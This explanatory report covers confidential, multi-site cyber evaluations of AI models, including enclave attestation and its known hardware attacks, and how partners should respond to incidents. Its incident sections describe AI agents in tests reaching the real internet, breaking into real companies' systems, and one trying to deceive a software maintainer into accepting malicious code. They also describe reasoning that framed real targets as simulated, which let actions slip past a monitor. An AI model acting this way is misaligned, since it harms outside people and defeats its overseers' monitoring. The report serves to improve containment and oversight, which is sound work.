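There seems to be no neutral host yet that holds both a closed frontier model and someone else's secret tasks. In March 2026, NIST was looking for companies to host models for CAISI's national security tests, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Those were open-weight models, which have no secret weights to protect.

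A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, runs the test and proves that those weights produced the answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) demonstrated this for benchmark results on models up to medium-sized transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. This stops a developer from secretly switching models. However, the developer has to see the tasks to compute the proof, so the evaluator can't keep them private.

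Proofs are also slow, although they have improved quickly. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), one system needed 3,652 seconds to prove a calculation by the small 2019 model GPT-2, and a later one needed 21.8. A third has proved a calculation by a model with 400 billion parameters, taking about 72 times as long per processor as the model takes to process its prompt. At that rate, an hour of prompt processing would take three days to prove. The proof also covers a simplified version of the model, with compressed weights and integer arithmetic, which may not behave exactly like the version customers use.

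Computation on encrypted data would hide the tasks as well. The evaluator encrypts a prompt, the developer's software processes it without decrypting it, and only the evaluator can read the answer. This is very slow for large language models, and no published cyber evaluation appears to have used it. For a test that runs to millions of tokens, a trusted execution environment is the only technical option that currently looks practical.

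### A run inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is loaded in the enclave.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for testing models this way, and Trask and colleagues describe a similar one. Combining the two, a run would work like this:

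1. The developer and the task owner agree on the software that will run the test. They publish its source code in a form that always builds into an identical copy, so that anyone can calculate the hash it should have.
2. Each side commits to its own material by sharing a hash of it, which doesn't reveal the weights or the tasks.
3. One party rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers. The enclave creates a pair of keys, a public one that others can use to lock data and a private one that never leaves it.
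4. The processor measures each layer of software as it loads, then signs the measurements together with the public key. Both sides check that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurements match the expected hashes. They also check that the statement includes a random number they have just sent, which rules out an old attestation.
5. Each side uploads its material in encrypted form, along with a decryption key that only this enclave can unlock.
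6. The enclave decrypts the material, compares it with the committed hashes and runs the test in a sandbox.
7. The enclave signs the score, sends it out and shuts down. The memory keys disappear with it.

In simplified form, the final signature covers four items:

signature = Sign(*m*, H(*M*), H(*T*), *R*)

Here *m* is the measurement of the enclave's software, H(*M*) is the hash of the model, H(*T*) is the hash of the tasks and scoring code, and *R* is the result. Schnabl and colleagues publish these signed statements in a public log.

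The developer may also want to hide the program that runs the model, but hidden code could copy the tasks and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that can't use the network. A model's secrets lie mostly in how it combines ordinary mathematical operations, so the developer can hide the combination while the evaluator checks that each operation is harmless.

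An enclave might also give evaluators more access than they have now. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which an auditor could record or alter a model's internal activity without being able to take the weights away. Controls on outgoing data would limit what the auditor could export.

### What the signature proves

If the hardware is sound, the signature proves which program ran, on which model and tasks, and what score it produced. Neither side can swap its material afterwards. If two sites publish the same task hash, readers know the sites used the same tasks, even if nobody outside has seen them.

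The signature does not show that the test was sound. Results from a grading program that marks every answer correct will still carry a valid signature, as will results from a cyber range with a misconfigured router. Independent reviewers still have to inspect the tasks, and they should sign a statement that includes the task hash so that readers know which version the reviewers approved.

The signature also doesn't show that the developer submitted the model it sells. It could have supplied a weaker checkpoint, or one with different safeguards. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the public service inside an enclave too, where it can attest to users that its model has the same hash as the tested one. That would be a major change for a large commercial service. An easier method is to compare the statistical pattern of the two models' replies, but *FlashProve-Next* reports that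 such tests fail when a provider swaps in another model for 20% of requests or fewer.

A valid signature also doesn't show how many other runs there were, so an evaluator could repeat the test and publish only its preferred score. To prevent this, the partners should record every run in the log before it starts, including any they later abandon.

### Who has tried it

The non-profit OpenMined builds PySyft, open-source software for computing on data that organisations don't want to share. In 2024 it tried an enclave evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used no secret material. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tasks. Each side also provided a fake version of its material so that researchers could write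 and check the test code without seeing the original.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. In a federated evaluation with many tasks and several partners, approval could become a serious burden unless the partners approve whole classes of task at once.

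The first test in which both the model and the prompts were actually confidential took place in 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

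*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) identifies cybersecurity as an area where this protection is particularly important. But the pilot only involved sending prompts and scoring replies, so it doesn't show that the method works for an agent attacking a network. It does show that a large developer's lawyers and security staff can accept the method, which was far from certain.

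NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March. CAISI and OpenMined will study how to measure AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. They plan to use PySyft in actual evaluations and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists the techniques that OpenMined combines, including enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy, which adds noise to results to reveal less about individual records. NIST has not said which of these CAISI will use. Its announcement mentions measuring effects on workforce productivity but does not mention cyber tests, and no results appear to be public yet. The agreement is evidence of official interest, but it does not yet give cyber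 partners a tested procedure.

### Costs and known attacks

Early enclaves were too slow for large models. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without graphics chips (GPUs), and had to compress Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to fit it into memory.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
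| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The summary of their paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor. Their measurements put the enclave at about 48 times the cost of the GPU. If the enclave processed every token at 1.84 per second, an attempt that used AISI's full cap of 2.5 million tokens would take more than two weeks.

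GPUs with built-in protection have removed most of this penalty. *FlashProve-Next* cites a study in which enclave mode on an NVIDIA H100 reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once, and by 15.4% with a single request. An agent waits for each reply before it takes the next step, so a site that runs one attempt at a time should expect a loss closer to 15.4%, which is still modest for an important test.

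The largest models need many GPUs. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that protection did not extend across several GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that can encrypt the links between them. Model size is therefore no longer a fundamental barrier, although the Gemini pilot used a small model.

Security is a bigger concern. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke recent Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They placed a device between the memory and the rest of the machine to record the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. They worked out the secret key behind an Intel processor's attestations by recognising repeated patterns in the traffic while the processor was signing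 something.

An attacker with that key can attest to software that isn't running in an enclave. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as coming from another, and ran unprotected GPU workloads that appeared protected. In a federated evaluation, a partner could use these attacks to persuade the others to upload their weights or tasks to a machine it could read.

Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD both regard physical attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that Intel can't fix the memory encryption with a software update and that AMD plans no new firmware.

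Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors, using only software. An attacker with that secret could probably imitate a fully updated chip. Checking the software version would therefore not be enough, and partners should refuse to use Milan processors.

These attacks weaken one of the main arguments for enclaves. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. On the machines that Chuang and colleagues attacked, anyone with physical access could break it alone. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust the company whose model they were testing. There is no sign that Google abused that trust, and the pilot was much harder to cheat than ordinary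 remote access. But for an important cyber evaluation, the enclave should run in a data centre that neither the developer nor the task owner controls. The partners could also accept attestations only from listed processors in known locations, as Chuang and colleagues recommend.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makes of enclave so that readers can choose which to trust. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also gives attackers more places to steal the weights and tasks. Suppose each make has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With three makes, the chance that an attacker could forge all three results is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that at least one leaks the weights and tasks is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The risks aren't actually independent, since one technique worked against both Intel and AMD. For a sensitive model, one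 carefully chosen site is probably better.

### Sending the model to the data

Medical AI faces a similar problem because hospitals often can't share patient records. MedPerf, a platform run by MLCommons, sends the model to the hospital instead. The hospital runs it on its own data and returns only the scores, so results from many hospitals can be combined without collecting the records in one place.

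A cyber evaluation could copy this arrangement. For example, the owner of a government network replica could run a model on its own premises and report how many steps the model completed, giving the coordinator results from an environment it could never have hosted. As in medicine, the partners would need to agree beforehand on how to prepare the data and calculate the score, because the coordinator cannot inspect the raw data later.

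Sending the model to the data protects only the data, since the hospital receives the model. That may be acceptable for an open model or one under contract, but not for an unreleased frontier model without safeguards. Trask and colleagues note that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside an enclave on Google's cloud. This protects both the model and the data.

A medical imaging model typically takes one scan and gives one answer, so a hospital can keep it isolated from other systems. But a cyber agent has to act on its test environment, and its score depends on how that environment responds.

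### Why a cyber test doesn't fit inside the box

No published evaluation appears to have run a cyber agent inside an enclave. One obstacle is that enclaves protect secrets by restricting communication. The rule that hidden code may not use the network works when the test is a list of questions, but a cyber test consists mostly of network traffic.

Space is another problem. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and some of Irregular's targets are physical phones and routers, which can't run inside a processor.

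The model itself may also attack the enclave. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in any layer of the enclave's software could expose its contents. In most confidential computing, that software only has to withstand outsiders. In a cyber test, the partners would be running a model capable of attacks inside the enclave, with its safeguards off and instructions to break into systems. If a target shared an operating system with the weights, an exploit meant for the target might also expose the weights.

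Separating the model from its targets would be safer. The developer's model would run in an enclave that could connect only to the range, which would stay with its owner, and the agent's commands would travel through an encrypted channel. The developer wouldn't see the tasks, and the range owner would see the commands but not the weights, as a customer does when using a model over the internet. The owner could also keep full transcripts, which it would need to tell whether a failure came from a broken environment or a weak model.

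The signature could then show which model wrote the commands, but not that the range was working as described or that the model reached the goal. The range owner could publish hashes of its machine images, but these wouldn't prove that the machines were running those images. Readers would have to rely on a reviewer who had inspected the range. The developer also couldn't watch what its unfiltered model was doing, so the range owner would need to be able to stop the run.

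For a simple capture-the-flag task, the partners could put the agent's tools and the target machine in a second enclave, which would sign the score. Together, the two enclaves' attestations would cover the whole test. This would be a sensible first trial, since the tasks already exist in a standard format and need only one or two machines. Starting with an open-weight model would be best, so that a mistake in the design wouldn't expose anything valuable.

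### Linking cyber ranges

Some tests need environments from more than one owner. For example, an attack might start in an office network at one site and end in an industrial control system at another. Organisations that train human defenders have already built software to link cyber ranges across sites.

A recent example is ACTING, a project supported by the European Defence Fund. *ACTING* (Christou, Michalopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that connects independently owned ranges but owns none itself. An exercise designer draws the machines, networks and events on a visual canvas. The platform converts the design into a structured text file in a common language, which describes the equipment and the plot, including the planned attacks and the actions expected from trainees.

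A broker component then compares the design with a register of each range's capabilities and free capacity. It picks a suitable range or combination of ranges, or suggests alternatives if none is available. If the resources are free, the platform reserves them, asks the range owners to activate them, and coordinates the exercise.

During the exercise, a module at each range records what the trainees do and links each action to a person. A central module collects this data, uses the individual measurements to score each part of the exercise, and combines those scores into a final score. Trainers can see the results almost immediately and can deduct points when a trainee asks for a hint.

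Christou and colleagues present three scenarios, including an attack on satellite navigation signals followed by ransomware in the maritime sector. In another, trainees must find and contain an intruder on a military base's network.

The common language would be useful for AI evaluations because it could describe a test that spans several sites. The simulated users, who can browse the web, respond to phishing or carry out attacks on a schedule, would also be useful. Simulated defenders would make a range like "The Last Ones" more realistic.

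The scoring would need more work. ACTING uses four main kinds of measurement for practical exercises, which suit AI agents to different degrees:

| Measurement | Example for a trainee | Use with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long it took to enable a firewall | Only alongside token use, since speed depends on the hardware |
| Quantity | Number of commands carried out | Poor as a score, because an agent can produce thousands |
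| Sequence | How closely the commands match a model solution | Useful for analysis, but would penalise a valid new route |
| Task | Whether the trainee blocked a particular port | Good, since a program can check the outcome |

The partners would also have to change where the scoring happens. In ACTING, the central module receives a file with the reference solutions and the places to look for evidence. That is reasonable for a training course, but in an AI evaluation it would reveal secret tasks to the coordinator. Each range should instead check its own part of the attack and send out only the agreed result. If an attack crosses several ranges, the ranges would still need to share a run number and synchronised timestamps so that the coordinator could connect the steps.

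Human trainees usually do an exercise once, while evaluators need many attempts from the same starting point. Every linked range would have to reset completely after each attempt, removing any accounts or files the agent had created. The records would have to identify the model version, agent scaffold and attempt number instead of a person. ACTING lets trainers change the behaviour of simulated users during an exercise, and evaluators would need to disable this to keep conditions the same across attempts.

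ACTING's trainees are mostly defenders, and the attacks they face are scripted. An AI agent that tries to detect and contain an intruder could take a trainee's place fairly easily. Testing an AI attacker would be harder, because it might do something the designer hadn't planned for, and the connection between two ranges would give it another route out.

There is little evidence yet of how well the platform works. Christou and colleagues leave measurements and comparisons with other systems to future work, so it isn't clear how much delay the links add or how often they fail. A slow connection could make an attack time out, which could be mistaken for a limit of the model. Before using linked ranges for a real evaluation, partners could run a scripted attack with a known result, first with all the machines at one site and then with the same machines split between two sites. If the script fails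 only when the machines are split, the link is the cause.

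## Containing the tests and handling incidents across organisations

Every site that joins a federated cyber evaluation gives the agents another possible way out, because each site has its own configuration, network connections and staff. Suppose each site has a 3% chance of leaving an unintended path to the internet open. With five independent sites, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

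Dividing the work also makes it easier for each organisation to assume that another is monitoring the test. The task owner may expect the site to monitor its traffic, the site may expect the developer to read the model's requests, and the developer may expect the task owner to have checked the environment. Tests went wrong in several incidents that came to light in 2026. None happened in a full federated evaluation, but in each case one organisation supplied the test environment and another supplied the model.

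### AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI put seven models through 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI chose to let the agents use the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and to test them with the developers' misuse filters off.

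In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. No agent broke out of its sandbox, because AISI had left internet access open.

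By these figures, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the other models' 44. But these rates are a poor guide to how each model behaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. In a federated evaluation, an incident could spread between sites in the same way, even without a direct connection, which would also spoil any comparison of their results.

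The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Detection had taken up to three days because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

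AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. Before publishing, it also notified GitHub, the code-sharing platform that the agents had used. The two organisations removed what the agents had left there and informed the users whom the agents had contacted. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

The task may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough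 as models improved.

In its report, AISI commits to three changes. First, evaluators will have to justify internet access each time, and the ranges will get finer controls over what agents can reach. Second, new monitoring will flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. Third, AISI will design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will check that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

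On 23 October, AISI followed this with an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* has a firmer title than the description AISI used in August, when AISI could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

### Four developers and one testing company

In 2026, it emerged that models from four competing developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) had reached the open internet during Irregular's tests and broken into real organisations' systems.

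After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 past runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 24 July the company had found three incidents across six runs. In the most serious, four runs attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

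Irregular had provided the environment, and Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. Either could have found the fault by comparing the prompt with what the machines could reach.

| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
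|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The earliest known in January 2026 | Its own review, in July and August | 30 July for the first three |
| OpenAI | Not published | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | Apparently from Irregular, in late July | Early August |
| Google | May 2026 | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

The notice dates for Meta and Google come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

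Google confirmed its case only after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Google said its model had stopped by itself each time, and that it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a weak reason for not publishing, because the model had still entered three companies' systems and the test environment had failed. In August, Irregular had declined to say whether any other clients were affected (The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), so outsiders learned of a fourth developer only in September.

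Even a careful search can miss cases. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first scan had left out. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside company.

Spot checks would probably not have found the problem earlier. It occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

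Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario that several customers used. Its engineers had invented a company name and checked it, but missed a real web domain that matched. Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The incidents were hard to spot because an agent doing its assigned task in a cyber test already looks like an attacker. Developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to recheck an environment.

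This account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes him and notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Woodward pointed out that outsiders can't check Irregular's claims without dates or the names of the people responsible for the fixes. AISI's report gave the number of incidents, the models and the dates.

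Sharing a supplier means there is one environment to check instead of four, but a fault that the check misses affects every customer. News of the fault also spread slowly. Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. During those six days, another customer could have kept running the same scenario without knowing about the fault.

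A federated evaluation would have the same weakness if every site installed one owner's task package or rented machines from one host. Partners should list their shared suppliers before testing starts. Contracts should require each supplier to warn all partners about a fault immediately, and allow it to do so without naming the customer that found the fault. Someone who doesn't work for the supplier should also test the environment at each site.

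### Checks before and during a run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, the tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution.

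Prompts have to state the permitted targets, actions and networks. Anthropic wants these boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If someone has misconfigured the network, an instruction still applies, but a claim may be false and lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. This matters even more in a federated evaluation, where the person who writes the prompt may never have seen the site.

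Finally, a monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope. The partners can score the runs it ends under the same rule as other cheating attempts.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show that access to a model's reasoning can help or hinder detection. A monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because the model's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would have caught the incident only because the model's reasoning acknowledged the harm. Sites should therefore use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that reads only commands and network traffic. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning secret would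 have to run the reasoning monitor itself.

For each of these checks, the agreement should name one responsible person at each site. If two partners share the responsibility, each may leave it to the other, as seems to have happened with the connection that Anthropic and Irregular both thought was closed.

### A joint incident procedure

No published cyber evaluation appears to have used a detailed procedure for handling an incident across several organisations. The following proposal is based on what went well and badly in these cases.

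| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| At the first credible sign | Any partner | Orders all sites to stop |
| Within an hour | Every site and the developer | End all runs, isolate the machines and cut off access to the model |
| The same day | The coordinator | Tells every partner, developer and shared supplier what it knows |
| Within a day of identifying a victim | The named contact | Informs the affected organisation |
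| Within a week | The coordinator | Publishes a short factual notice |
| Before testing resumes | The coordinator, the developer and an outside reviewer | Confirm the cause and test the fix |

Any partner should be able to stop testing at every site without first proving that something is wrong. A false alarm may waste a day of testing, but that is much less harmful than letting an attack continue. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off every site at once. With an open-weight model, each site has to stop its own copy, so the partners should practise this beforehand. AISI contained its incident in an hour, but it controlled all the machines itself.

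The partners also need contacts who are available at weekends. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and told Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday.

After an incident, sites should isolate their machines without deleting them, and should keep the transcripts, network logs, prompts and configuration files. Someone should record any accounts or files that an agent has left on outside services before they are removed. The developer should keep the exact version of the model. Anthropic could later test its explanations by restarting models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence given to them. The coordinator should also set aside the results of any runs that might be affected.

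Each site should then search its earlier runs for the same fault. The search should begin with what the machines could reach, because Anthropic's first scan missed runs that nobody had thought were connected to the internet. Partners may need to see each other's transcripts to do this, and Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on the terms for sharing them. Otherwise, lawyers could spend days deciding who may read the transcripts.

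One named person should speak to victims on behalf of all the partners. The best choice is usually someone at the site where the attack originated, because that site has the network logs. In Irregular's scenario, models from several developers attacked the same real domain, so its owner could have received separate messages about what looked like one series of break-ins. The contact should explain which systems the agent reached, when, and what data it took, and should offer help with repairs. If the victim doesn't reply, the contact can try its hosting company or the national cyber security agency.

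No one should delay this message to keep the tasks secret, because the contact can describe the attack without revealing the rest of the test. If the agent also found an unknown flaw in someone's software, the partners should report it under the disclosure rules they have already agreed.

The public notice should give the number of incidents, the models, the dates and the steps taken, but leave the causes open. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said its earlier claims had been too strong. Partners that disagree about the cause can each publish their own view later. The partners should publish the notice even if the model stopped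 by itself, since other evaluators can still learn from the fault.

**When to resume.** The power to stop tests should be widely shared, but a site should not be able to restart them on its own. Someone from outside the site should first reproduce the fault on a copy of the original setup and check that the fix removes it. Sites that don't share the faulty component can restart sooner, and tests without internet access can restart before those that need it. Partners should allow time for a pause in their schedule. Anthropic reported on 31 August, more than five weeks after it first stopped testing, that it had resumed its external evaluations. A pause that long would use up an entire 30-day access window.

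### How much realism to give up

The simplest way to prevent such incidents is to remove internet access, but this makes a test less realistic. Irregular argues that access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. An agent without internet access can't look up a newly published weakness or download a tool the evaluators didn't think to provide. It may then fail at an attack that would work in practice, and a developer could release a dangerous model based on that result.

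Sites that restrict internet access can restore much of what agents lose by providing local copies of software libraries, access to approved websites and simulated online services. These measures won't cover everything, since someone has to decide in advance what an agent might need. However, open access can also distort scores, because agents sometimes copy published answers to public tasks. No published study appears to have measured how much internet access helps on a private range, where there are no answers to find.

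Partners can also use simulations to study whether a model would attack outside systems. When Anthropic simulated parts of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The models sometimes noticed that the environment was simulated, so these results may not predict how they would act on the real internet.

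A site without internet access still needs live monitoring and a way to stop tests quickly, because models can escape from an isolated environment. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had done so by using a previously unknown software flaw.

For most federated tests, a closed network with local copies of common tools is the best default. If the partners need to know what a model can do with wider access, the site with the best monitoring should run a few more attempts through a filtered connection, watched by a person who can end them. The partners should report these results separately. Using one site means that no second site could confirm the results, but only one organisation would have to control a model that could reach the outside world.

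## Combining the partners' results and checking them

After the runs, the coordinator has a score from every site and must decide whether the scores agree well enough to combine and whether it can trust each one. Organisations that took no part in the test also have to decide whether to accept the result. Medical researchers and measurement laboratories have dealt with these problems for decades, but AI evaluators have tried few of their methods on cyber tests.

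### Averaging three sites that disagree

Statisticians often combine results from several places with a random-effects model, which treats each site's score as the sum of three parts:

site's score = common rate + site effect + sampling noise

The common rate is the success rate the partners want to know, and sampling noise is the variation between repeated runs at the same site.

Suppose three sites run the same tasks on the same model and report success rates of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.46. Each rate has a standard error of 0.03, about what 250 attempts at equally hard tasks would give, so sampling noise will usually move it by less than 0.06 in either direction.

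The mean of the three scores is 0.367. To see whether noise alone could explain the differences, the coordinator can calculate a heterogeneity statistic, Q. It divides each site's distance from the mean by the standard error, squares the answers and adds them up:

Q = 4.9 + 0.8 + 9.7 = 15.4

With three sites, Q has 2 degrees of freedom. If the sites differed only by chance, Q would average 2 and would reach 15.4 or more in about one in 2,000 evaluations, so chance alone almost certainly doesn't explain their differences.

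The coordinator can also estimate how large the site effects are. The variance of the three scores is 0.0069, and sampling noise accounts for 0.0009 of it. The remaining 0.0060 corresponds to a standard deviation between sites of about 0.078, more than twice the standard deviation due to sampling noise.

| | Ignoring site effects | Including site effects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 0.017 | 0.048 |
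| 95% interval | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.57 |

The second interval, about plus or minus 0.21, is so wide partly because three sites give little information about how much sites vary, so the coordinator has to multiply the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. More attempts at each site would hardly narrow it, because the standard error would stay above 0.045 no matter how many attempts were made. Ten sites with the same spread would narrow the interval to about plus or minus 0.06.

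### When to investigate instead

An interval from 16% to 57% is too wide to inform most decisions. In a case like this, the coordinator should publish the three scores separately and look for the cause of the difference.

It should not assume that the outlying score is wrong. The network fault in the earlier example lowered the measured rate from a true 0.46 to 0.32, which is the average of the two lower scores here. The two lower-scoring sites could have the same fault, and the third could be the only one working properly. Or the agents at the third site could have found published solutions online. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but comparing results task by task would probably narrow it down.

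The third site may also have scored higher for a legitimate reason, such as better prompts that the protocol allowed. In that case, 0.46 is a sound measurement of what the model can do with good prompting. Someone who wants to know how dangerous the model could be should then use the highest sound score, because an average would include the failures of less skilled testers.

The partners should agree beforehand on what will trigger an investigation. A Q above 6 is a reasonable trigger, because with three sites it would occur by chance alone about 5% of the time. But a low Q does not prove that the sites agree, because even if the spread between sites were as large as the sampling noise in this example, Q would exceed 6 only about 22% of the time. The partners should also set a limit on the gap between any two sites, based on how large an error would change the decision.

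Even when the sites agree, the interval around their average applies only to the tasks they ran. If the test has 40 tasks and the model's success rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 0.06 to any estimate of the model's general cyber ability. Running the same tasks at more sites doesn't reduce this error.

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, note that evaluators often treat test prompts as independent when they are not. Their method groups similar prompts before estimating performance, and it reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of resistance to attack. A cyber benchmark with 23 variants of each of 16 programs has 368 tasks. If results for variants of the same program had a correlation of 0.8,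 those tasks would provide only about as much information as 20 unrelated ones.

When each partner runs its own private tasks, the coordinator should not average the scores. A low score could come from a faulty site or from hard tasks, and the coordinator cannot tell which. To separate the two, partners can add a small set of common tasks that every site runs, and use those results to estimate how much each site affects the scores.

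### What HiBayES adds

Calculating Q reduces each site to a single number, which hides the tasks that caused the difference. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, developed at AISI, that works from the individual attempts. It is hierarchical, meaning that it accounts for how attempts are grouped into tasks and tasks into benchmarks. It is also Bayesian, meaning that the evaluators state a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, and the software updates it with the data.

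A simple version for a federated evaluation could look like this, where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model + easiness of the task + effect of the site

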